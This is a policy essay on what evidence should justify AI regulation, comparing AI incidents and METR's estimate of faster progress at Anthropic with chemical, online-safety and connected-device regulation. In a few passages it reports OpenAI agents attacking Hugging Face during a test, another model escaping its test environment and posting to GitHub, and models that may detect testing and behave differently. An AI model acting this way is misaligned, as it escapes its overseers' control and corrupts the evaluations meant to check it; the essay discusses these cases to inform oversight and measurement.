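In October, serious harm seemed possible within days. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

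Supporters of legislation see this as evidence that AI can now find critical flaws in software that most of the web depends on, and that a criminal may find the next one first. Opponents stress that defenders using AI found the problem first and that the usual repair process worked. It is also unclear what a law on frontier developers would have changed, since the researchers were using the models for a legitimate purpose.

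The lack of mass attacks does little to settle whether the danger was exaggerated, because the emergency work may have averted them. Five days is also a short time, and the owner of a hacked website may not notice for months. The websites that did not install the fixes would provide a better test. If many stayed exposed for weeks and attackers still left them alone, the fears were probably excessive.

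### METR's estimate of faster progress

METR's November study of Anthropic is about how quickly the danger might change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how it was done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

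Anthropic's scores on the main measure, an index of benchmark results, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

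Cotra (2026) gives the most alarming reading in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in this study or see the unredacted version. She argues that if progress has doubled, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. A model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

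Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten because researchers working faster also use up the easy ideas faster. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

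On her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

This evidence calls for caution because the measurements mostly concern well-specified tasks, and real work is messier. Cotra's factor of ten depends on the assumptions of a very simple model. The staff reports that seem to confirm it are also weak evidence. METR (2026) noted in its May review of an earlier Anthropic survey that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He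 thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but few outsiders can examine them. METR also discloses that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Faster progress shortens the warning time, though it is not itself a harm. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI will change as much during the eighteen months a bill might take to pass as it used to in three years. Forecasts also need wider margins of error. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

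### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Several reported incidents in one summer may not be a trend, because the number of reports depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them companies notice and disclose. When reporting is voluntary, nobody knows that share.

Suppose 100 incidents occur in one year and companies report 20 of them. The next year only 80 occur, but companies search their records harder and report 40. Reported incidents have doubled, while actual incidents have fallen by a fifth. If agents also completed four times as many tasks in the second year, the number of incidents per task has fallen by 80%.

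| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Share that companies report | 20% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Tasks that agents carried out | 10 million | 40 million |
| True incidents per million tasks | 10 | 2 |

A minister who sees only the number of reported incidents cannot tell this improvement from a deterioration. If companies had still been reporting only 20% of incidents in the second year, 40 reports would have meant 200 incidents.

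The summer's incidents had this problem. The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about it two months later, after OpenAI had searched its records for misbehaviour. A chart by date of disclosure would put the two in the wrong order. OpenAI also revealed, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, that another model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The chart would partly measure how hard OpenAI was searching, because a developer that never checks its agents would have nothing to disclose.

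A law's definitions also affect which incidents must be reported. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the Hugging Face attack as an example. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the Act's reporting duty covers only events outside "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test. The draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why the duty seems to exclude the Act's own example.

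Auditors could estimate how many incidents companies fail to report. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in the second year, and auditors searching independently find 20, of which companies had already reported 10. Companies then seem to report about half of all incidents, so the total is about 80. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The estimate is too low if auditors and companies tend to find the same conspicuous cases.

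### How far experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues write that some risks are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. They give no single probability of catastrophe. They think that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. METR's later estimate is evidence for acceleration. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition of the Bengio report discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms, whereas the 2026 edition describes real incidents. On Mythos itself, he found views ranging from potential damage in the hundreds of billions to the claim that small, open models can do similar things. If that claim is true, the danger is already beyond the reach of a law that covers only frontier developers.

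The most serious dissent comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly however fast the methods improve. They expect defenders to adapt along the way, and they would rather make society more resilient than restrict models. The official assessment by Bengio and colleagues lists Narayanan among its senior advisers and Kapoor in its writing group. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly a capability in a laboratory leads to large effects outside it.

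The events of 2026 do not clearly favour either side. The PHP episode went roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since defenders used the same tools and coped. The attack on Hugging Face fits their view less well, because the agents did not have to wait for any organisation to adopt them. A sceptic can accept METR's figure and still doubt that hospitals, armies or criminals will change twice as fast.

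Estimates of the risk vary widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and nobody has a record of accuracy on such questions, so a legislator should not rely heavily on either figure. The dispute matters less for some laws than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour better monitoring of how AI is used and how it fails, so a sceptic about catastrophe can support a law that produces information while opposing one that restricts models.

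### Strong evidence before a disaster

Evidence of danger is strong if it would be much more likely to turn up if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that voluntary measures will fail to prevent a catastrophe. A finding that is twice as likely if they will fail as if they will not should raise the figure to 18%, and one that is twenty times as likely should raise it to 69%. Three weaker findings that are each three times as likely would together raise it to 75%, but only if they are independent. Much of the evidence from 2026 is not independent, because OpenAI and Anthropic controlled most of the access to it, and METR's staff took part in both the Hugging Face investigation and the Anthropic study.

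For hacking, a stronger test would use a realistic target with people defending it. AISI could build a copy of a hospital network, staff it with a normal security team, and randomly give some moderately skilled attackers a frontier model and others only ordinary tools. If those with the model got in far more often, that would settle much of what the Mythos tests left open, without endangering patients. Before the trial starts, AISI should publish the result that would count as dangerous, so that neither side can change the threshold afterwards.

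The most useful evidence about agents acting without permission would be how often it happens in a random sample of real tasks. The sample has to be large to show that such incidents are rare. If auditors check 30,000 randomly chosen tasks and find no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would have about 100 incidents a day.

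Repeated failure would be stronger evidence still, because a single escape may be the result of one badly designed test environment. That explanation would be much less plausible if agents escaped again after OpenAI had repaired the faults its report identified, or if they escaped in a similar way at a developer with different models and engineers.

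## Chemicals: from voluntary testing to a duty to provide data

Developers hold much of the evidence that would settle disputes about frontier AI. American chemicals law shows how much it matters what a regulator must prove before it can demand such evidence. From 1976 to 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed some evidence about a chemical already on the market before it could demand more.

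### The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976

Congress began debating the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1971. Both industry and environmental groups opposed it, and it passed only after a series of compromises in 1976, an election year, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. Congress declared in the Act that manufacturers should be responsible for developing data on their chemicals. But about 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without testing.

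To require tests on one of these chemicals, EPA had to issue a formal rule. It had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced a lot of it and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), EPA officials said such a rule took between two and ten years. *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007), a study for the campaign group Environmental Defense, calls the requirement to make these findings "a classic Catch 22" because EPA usually had little or no data with which to justify testing.

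The results were meagre. By 1990 EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990). By 2007 it had required tests on about 200, or one in 300 of those in use in 1979. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, testimony to Congress in 2013, reported that EPA had required tests on 34 more since 2009 and estimated that it would need at least ten years to assess the 83 chemicals it had prioritized. By the time Congress reformed the Act in 2016, EPA's list had grown to about 85,000 chemicals, but the agency had used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five chemicals or groups. Congress had already singled out one of the five, PCBs, in the 1976 Act.

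EPA did much better with new chemicals, for which the Act set a lower standard. It could restrict a new chemical that might pose an unreasonable risk if there was too little information to judge it. Companies had submitted about 33,000 new chemicals by the time of GAO's 2007 report, and EPA's reviews had led to some action on more than 3,800 of them, more than one in nine. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the lower standard. The 3,800 include more than 1,700 chemicals that companies withdrew, not always because of EPA, and a company gives up more easily on a product it has not started selling. But the same agency was applying the same Act, and these differences are too small to explain the whole gap.

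### The asbestos ruling

Restricting an existing chemical was even harder than getting it tested. EPA had to show that the chemical presented an unreasonable risk, choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately, and support its decision with substantial evidence.

Asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, should have been the easiest case. EPA started work on it in 1979, and an expert panel reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 the agency issued a staged ban on almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

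Asbestos manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that EPA could use the Act against asbestos, but objected mainly that it had compared a ban only with no further regulation. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. The court held that EPA should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked out the costs and benefits of each step up to a ban.

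Some of the court's other criticisms were fair. EPA had refused to weigh the harm from substitutes, although some were known carcinogens. A ban that moves workers from one carcinogen to another may achieve little. For asbestos pipe, the ban would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. But EPA had probably understated the benefits, because it counted only the lives saved by 2000 and asbestos diseases can take decades to appear.

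The evidence of risk from asbestos was about as strong as regulators ever get. The ban failed mainly for lack of remedy evidence, because EPA had not shown that every milder measure would be inadequate. The court sent the rule back for more work without forbidding a ban, but EPA had already spent ten years on it and did not try again under the old Act. A few products stayed banned, including flooring felt and some specialty papers, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter.

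### Responsible Care

With the law so hard to use, a lot depended on voluntary programmes. The best known, Responsible Care, covered how companies ran their plants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short.

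In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level predicted for a plant of its size and type.

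Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method relies mostly on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign that membership helped.

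Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants using a method designed to account for firms choosing whether to join the programme. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside it.

A progress report from the association could still have looked excellent, because toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. They could judge the voluntary programme only because a federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions publicly, whether or not their owners had joined it.

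The programme did respond. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that it made independent certification compulsory in 2005. King's essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with helping to improve the programme.

### The High Production Volume Challenge

EPA set up the High Production Volume Challenge in 1998 to get data that was very hard to demand under the 1976 Act. It asked companies to sponsor about 2,800 chemicals that the United States made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. Sponsoring a chemical meant publishing basic information on its hazards, such as whether it was poisonous or caused genetic mutations. EPA had found that 43% of these chemicals had no public data on any of six main types of hazard.

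Companies quickly pledged data on over 1,100 chemicals. A lawyer quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* (1999) equated this to nearly 20 years of progress at the old pace. Companies eventually sponsored 1,899 chemicals, or 88% of those that remained eligible. By July 2007 they had submitted what they considered final data for 959 of them, according to Denison's count. EPA had required tests on only about 200 chemicals in nearly three decades. The voluntary programme had therefore covered more chemicals than the binding law, because the law was badly designed.

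But almost half of the final data, due by the end of 2004, were still missing two and a half years later. Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the gaps and otherwise relied on existing studies, some of them unpublished, or on estimates from similar chemicals. This saved money and spared laboratory animals, but EPA or Environmental Defense asked for more information or testing on 83% of the initial plans they reviewed. Denison gave the industry a D overall and EPA a C-minus. He was writing for a campaign group, but most of his criticisms rest on counts that anyone could check.

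Nobody sponsored 265 of the chemicals. EPA had said it would require tests on any that companies left out, but to do so it had to use the 1976 Act. Its first rule took more than five years and eventually covered 16 chemicals. *No orphan left behind* (Denison and Tracy, 2012) welcomed EPA's latest proposal in January 2012, when the agency was still working on the last 45. The threat of mandatory testing was weak, and companies presumably knew it.

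The list also went out of date. EPA had based it on production in 1990, and by 2002 another 574 eligible chemicals had reached the threshold. Companies agreed to sponsor only 231 of those under an industry-run follow-up programme.

### Voluntary reporting on nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are substances with structures a few millionths of a millimetre across, which can behave differently from the same substance in larger pieces. In 2006 Britain's environment department, Defra, had so little evidence about their risks that it could not tell whether existing law covered them. It planned to gather information through voluntary reports and research, and then debate what controls were appropriate (Defra, 2009). British ministers later applied much the same reasoning to AI.

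The scheme received few reports. It began in September 2006 and had received nine submissions by May 2008, none of them in the latest quarter, according to Bergeson's *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (2008). The total after two years was eleven, including two from universities, according to CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009).

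EPA opened a similar American scheme in January 2008. By December, 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes NMSP Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies joined the part that involved developing new data. EPA called the scheme a success but acknowledged that the submissions covered less than a tenth of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials probably in production. The submissions also contained little safety data, and companies claimed much of the information was confidential, according to Environmental Protection's *EDF* (2009), which reports an Environmental Defense Fund press release.

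*Out of Hibernation* (Shudtz, 2009) reported that EPA soon said it would consider using its legal powers. In January 2017, EPA finally issued a rule that required companies to report what they already knew, but not to run new tests. Britain never replaced its voluntary scheme with a compulsory register. France created one, which received more than 3,000 declarations in 2013, its first year. Comparing that figure with Britain's eleven overstates the difference, because several companies in a supply chain may each declare the same material, but the difference is still very large.

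### REACH and the burden of proof

The European Union had a similar problem to the United States. About 100,000 chemicals that were on the market before 1981 needed no testing, and by the early 2000s governments had selected only 141 of them for detailed assessment. In October 2003 the European Commission proposed REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation and authorisation of chemicals. Its stated reasons were that existing law produced too little information and that official risk assessments were slow. The Commission was therefore responding to a failure to gather evidence, and did not first have to prove that the untested chemicals were dangerous.

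REACH took effect in June 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year generally may not sell it without registering it and supplying safety data. The requirements increase with volume. GAO counted up to 22 test results for a chemical at one tonne and up to 54 at 1,000 tonnes, compared with 18 under the American Challenge and none for existing chemicals under the 1976 Act. Companies may use existing studies or modelling instead of new tests.

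For the most hazardous chemicals, a company must also obtain authorisation for each use. It generally has to show that it can control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. But authorities that want to ban or restrict a chemical directly must still show that it poses an unacceptable risk. REACH therefore shifted almost all of the burden of producing data to companies, but only part of the burden of justifying restrictions.

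Companies had registered more than 21,000 chemicals by the last main deadline in 2018, fewer than the roughly 30,000 the EU had expected. The EU's estimate may have been too high, or companies may have dropped some chemicals to avoid the cost. A duty to provide data is much less useful if nobody checks the data, and many of the files were poor. German government institutes checked files for the highest-volume chemicals and found that about a third lacked some of the required data. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of files that its chemicals agency must check from 5% to 20%.

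Forecasts of the cost varied widely. In 2003 the Commission estimated that the law would cost €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion over 11 to 15 years, with possible health benefits of around €50 billion over 30 years. A study for the German industry federation BDI had predicted that, in the worst case, Germany alone would lose 2.35 million jobs. Job losses on that scale did not occur, although the final law was lighter than the early plans the study assessed. Small companies continued to complain about registration fees and the price of buying data from larger competitors. The health benefits remain hard to measure because many of the diseases take decades to develop and have other causes.

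### The American reform of 2016

Congress rewrote the 1976 Act in June 2016, and the House passed the new version by 403 votes to 12. Senators from both parties had introduced a compromise bill eight months before a chemical spill in West Virginia in January 2014. The spill left about 300,000 people without safe tap water, and officials had little data on how toxic the chemical was. The main industry association supported reform, partly because states were passing their own chemical laws and companies wanted a single national standard. The conflict between state laws and a single national standard also helped divide the Senate over AI in September 2026.

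The reform lets EPA order tests on a chemical when it needs the data for its reviews, without first finding a likely risk. The agency must ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical is safe, but it weighs them later when it chooses a remedy. The reform also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and set deadlines. EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can sell it.

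EPA has since restricted several chemicals. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, 35 years after its first attempt. But it finished most of its first ten evaluations late, and in 2023 GAO linked missed deadlines to poor workforce planning, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA’s Missed TSCA Deadlines* (2023). Manufacturers share a fee of about $4.3 million for each evaluation EPA starts. They complain that reviews of new chemicals, which should take 90 days, often take much longer. Such delays can keep a safer substitute off the market.

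EPA still has to justify its demands for data. In *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), an appeals court threw out an order to test a solvent's effects on birds because the agency had not adequately shown on the public record why it needed the test. The burden of justification is much lighter than it was before 2016, and it protects companies from pointless tests.

### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is that a regulator should need less evidence to demand information than to restrict a product. An AI law that let officials test a model only after showing that it was probably dangerous would repeat the mistake of the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act. Senator Warner's bill avoided this by requiring access before release.

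American experience also suggests that someone should be able to challenge claims of confidentiality. In 1990 and 1991 EPA reviewed 351 health and safety studies that companies had marked as confidential. It challenged 77 of the claims, and the companies changed every one. AI developers may have better reasons for secrecy than many chemical companies, but no public authority could check whether Anthropic's redactions to METR's study were necessary.

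REACH is a poor model for AI law in other respects. It can list up to 54 test results because toxicologists have agreed on methods, and two competent laboratories should get similar answers. Frontier AI has no comparable set of standard tests, and an AI model, unlike a chemical, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A statute that listed today's AI tests would soon require companies to run obsolete ones. Even for chemicals, the tests used in the Challenge were nearly 20 years old and did not cover hormone disruption.

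AI models are also replaced faster than chemicals. The EU could phase in REACH over 11 years because most chemicals on the market in 2007 would still be there in 2018. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so an evaluation that takes three years, as EPA's may, would mostly describe a product that nobody uses any more. Models with published weights are an exception, because people can keep using copies indefinitely.

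The small number of frontier developers would make a duty to provide data easier to apply to AI, however. More than 13,000 companies registered chemicals under REACH, while only a handful of developers build frontier models. These developers already run many of the tests a regulator would want to see, so handing over the results would cost them little compared with commissioning a new animal study. A regulator would also have far fewer files to check, though it would need staff who could understand them.

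## Online safety and connected devices: from codes of practice to statute

British ministers issued voluntary codes for social media companies and for makers of internet-connected household devices, and later replaced both with statutes. The evidence for the social media statute was mostly reports of harm and public anger. For connected devices, ministers also had a yearly count of how many manufacturers followed one of the code's main recommendations.

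### From a voluntary code to the Online Safety Act

The Digital Economy Act 2017 required the government to publish a code of practice for social media companies, but following it would be voluntary. Ministers consulted on the code in October 2017 in the Internet Safety Strategy, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2017). They published a draft in May 2018, along with plans for companies to report on how they handled harmful content, according to the official inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA, *Background*). The UK government's *Draft code of practice for providers of online social media platforms* dealt mainly with bullying and insults aimed at individuals.

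That same month the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, said he would legislate anyway. He had invited 14 companies to talks and only four had come, which he described as a strong reason to act. Attendance was a crude measure of compliance, since a company can skip a meeting and still protect its users.

The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* followed in April 2019. It said that existing voluntary and regulatory initiatives "have not gone far or fast enough" and differed too much between companies. Press Gazette reported that Hancock's successor, Jeremy Wright, declared the era of self-regulation over. Most of the supporting evidence was about harm. For example, UK-related reports of child sexual abuse images had risen from about 82,000 in 2017 to about 114,000 in 2018, though better detection may explain part of the rise. A gunman had also streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch,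 New Zealand, a few weeks before the paper was published.

Ministers published the final voluntary code in the same month as the white paper, so they never found out whether companies would follow it. They judged voluntary action by earlier, looser initiatives.

There was also little evidence that the proposed remedy would work. The white paper adopted a statutory duty of care, under which companies must reduce reasonably foreseeable harm and a regulator checks that they do. Two parliamentary committees had endorsed this model, according to Carnegie UK Trust's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021), which describes work the trust had sponsored. The model was based on workplace safety law, but nobody had tried it on social media.

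The government published a draft bill in May 2021, and the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, then had to write the detailed codes. Companies' duties on illegal content began in March 2025, and their main duties to protect children began on 25 July 2025.

### Molly Russell's death and inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. Her father, Ian, first spoke publicly about this in January 2019. Within weeks Instagram promised to ban graphic images of self-harm.

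Hancock had promised legislation eight months before the public learned of her death, which people sometimes credit with starting the Online Safety Act. Her father's campaign more plausibly made that promise harder to drop and focused the law on children.

The inquest ended in September 2022, while the bill was stalled in Parliament. In the last six months of her life, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. This was much better evidence of causation than ministers had in 2019, but it concerned one child and could not show how many others were at similar risk.

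It also took nearly five years to produce, partly because her family struggled to get data from the companies. Parliament responded by giving Ofcom the power to demand, on a coroner's behalf, information about a dead child's use of a platform. The inquest therefore supported a duty to supply information as well as a duty to prevent harm.

### The EU's code on disinformation

In April 2018 the European Commission called for a self-regulatory code of practice on disinformation and told platforms that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the code that October, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

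Europe's media regulators reported in May 2020 that the code had "significant weaknesses". According to Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, they wanted more openness about what companies were doing, more specific measures and more signatories. The Commission's own assessment in September found that the code had improved public scrutiny of the platforms but lacked performance indicators and a shared definition of disinformation, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation*. In its press release, *Disinformation* (2020), the Commission blamed the shortcomings mainly on the code's "self-regulatory nature".

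That diagnosis goes somewhat further than the evidence. The assessment mainly showed that nobody could tell how well the code worked. A voluntary code can contain indicators and definitions, and the Commission could have asked for a better one. An outside study commissioned by the Commission, *Study for the Assessment of the Implementation of the Code of Practice* (2020), concluded that the code had produced positive results overall.

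The Commission used both legislation and a voluntary code. It promised to address the shortcomings partly through the Digital Services Act, as EU Reporter's *Disinformation* (2020) noted, and signatories agreed a more detailed code in June 2022. Twitter left that code in May 2023, three months before the first duties under the Act began. It still had to comply with the Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections whether or not they have signed the code. Signing is still voluntary, but since July 2025 the code has had formal status under the Act, so regulators can treat following it as one way of reducing those risks.

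### Connected devices and a yearly count

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* in October 2018. IoT, the "internet of things", means internet-connected devices such as cameras, toys and door locks. One of the first of the code's 13 guidelines was that manufacturers should provide a public way for security researchers to report flaws.

Anyone with a web browser can check whether a company follows this guideline by looking for its published policy. Copper Horse, a British consultancy, has done so every year since 2018. Its founder, David Rogers, helped write the government's code and so had an interest in the code's success, but the firm publishes all its data. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for every year and covers manufacturers worldwide.

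| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | Events in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Code published in October |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Consultation on regulation |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Ministers announce a law in January |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Bill introduced in November |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | None (the survey added many manufacturers) |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Duties begin in April |
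| 2025 | 40.5% | First full year of duties |

The survey is a good example of measuring uptake, but it cannot have been the original reason for the law. When ministers announced in January 2020 that they would legislate, the only published figure was from 2018, before the code could have had any effect. The 13.3% figure came out that March, when the IoT Security Foundation, which commissions the survey, used it to argue for mandatory rules, according to IoT Alliance Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020). The later figures made the decision easier to defend, since four in five manufacturers still had no policy when the bill reached Parliament.

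The result also depends on which companies the researchers count. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* looked at 75 makers of popular devices and found that only 28% lacked an easy way to report flaws. A minister who cared mainly about the devices most people buy could have used such a sample to argue that the voluntary approach was working.

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 made only three of the code's subjects compulsory. Manufacturers that sell in Britain may not use universal default passwords, must provide a way to report flaws, and must state how long they will supply security updates.

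### What the device law changed

The headline figure rose by more than eight percentage points a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with about three a year from 2018 to 2023. But the 2023 figure was unusually low because Copper Horse had just enlarged its sample. Measured from 2022, the rise is about 4.5 points a year, almost the same as before. Panesar and colleagues see a continuing trend, not an acceleration, and estimate that full adoption would take until about 2040 at the current pace.

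The law looks more effective on a narrower measure, the share of manufacturers with both a policy and a timetable for responding to reports, as the Act requires. That share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies cite the Act, and the jump is hard to explain without it.

Panesar and colleagues also checked the manufacturers of popular devices sold in large shops. In British shops, the share of manufacturers with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025, reaching 100% at Currys, John Lewis and Argos. But the share also rose in American shops, which the British law does not cover, from 45% to 78%. Manufacturers may have adopted one policy for every country, or the American figure may have risen for other reasons, including a change in how the researchers chose products.

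A published policy also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the reports. The exercise-bike company Peloton answered only 11% of reports within the times its reporting platform recommends. Several new policies are in the legal pages of a website, where a researcher might never look. Once the law requires a policy, the number of policies becomes a weaker measure of security, because some companies will publish one only to comply.

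### Early results of the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act has most clearly changed what companies do. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain checked ages, up from 41 the previous August, and another ten blocked British visitors.

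The Act has also opened companies' own risk assessments to scrutiny. Ofcom obtained 104 of them in the first year and found notable flaws, according to its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025). No service rated itself a high risk for showing children suicide or self-harm material, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*, which is hard to believe of every service after the Russell inquest. Any AI law that relies on developers to grade their own models risks similarly unreliable assessments.

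There is much less evidence that children's exposure to harmful material has fallen. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares surveys of 11- to 17-year-olds from before and after the July 2025 duties. The share who recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70% before and 73% after. For the worst categories, which include pornography and material promoting suicide, it was 30% before and 31% after. But the share who said they had seen something inappropriate that upset, scared or disturbed them fell from 29% to 24%.

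The second survey took place only four to five months after the duties began, and children who have heard more about online harm may be more willing to report it. These results therefore do not show that the Act has failed. They do show that companies can change their behaviour substantially well before harm measurably changes, if it does at all.

The pattern is similar for children's complaints. Among the few children who reported harmful content, the share told that the platform would look into it rose from 13% to 27%, while the share who said the platform had removed it fell from 41% to 27%, according to Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*.

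A regular survey had estimated how many children used a false age online, but its organisers cancelled the latest round because the method no longer worked under the new codes, according to Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*. This rules out a useful comparison with earlier rounds. A government that wants to know whether a law works should choose metrics that will still work once the law is in force.

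### Free expression, cost and evasion

Critics of the Act warned that companies would remove lawful speech to avoid fines. In November 2022 ministers dropped planned duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults, largely for this reason. Soon after the children's duties began, users found that X and Reddit had put some posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza behind age checks. Ofcom itself is concerned that platforms are hiding harmless content from children, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. The objection is credible, but nobody has yet measured how much lawful speech the Act has suppressed.

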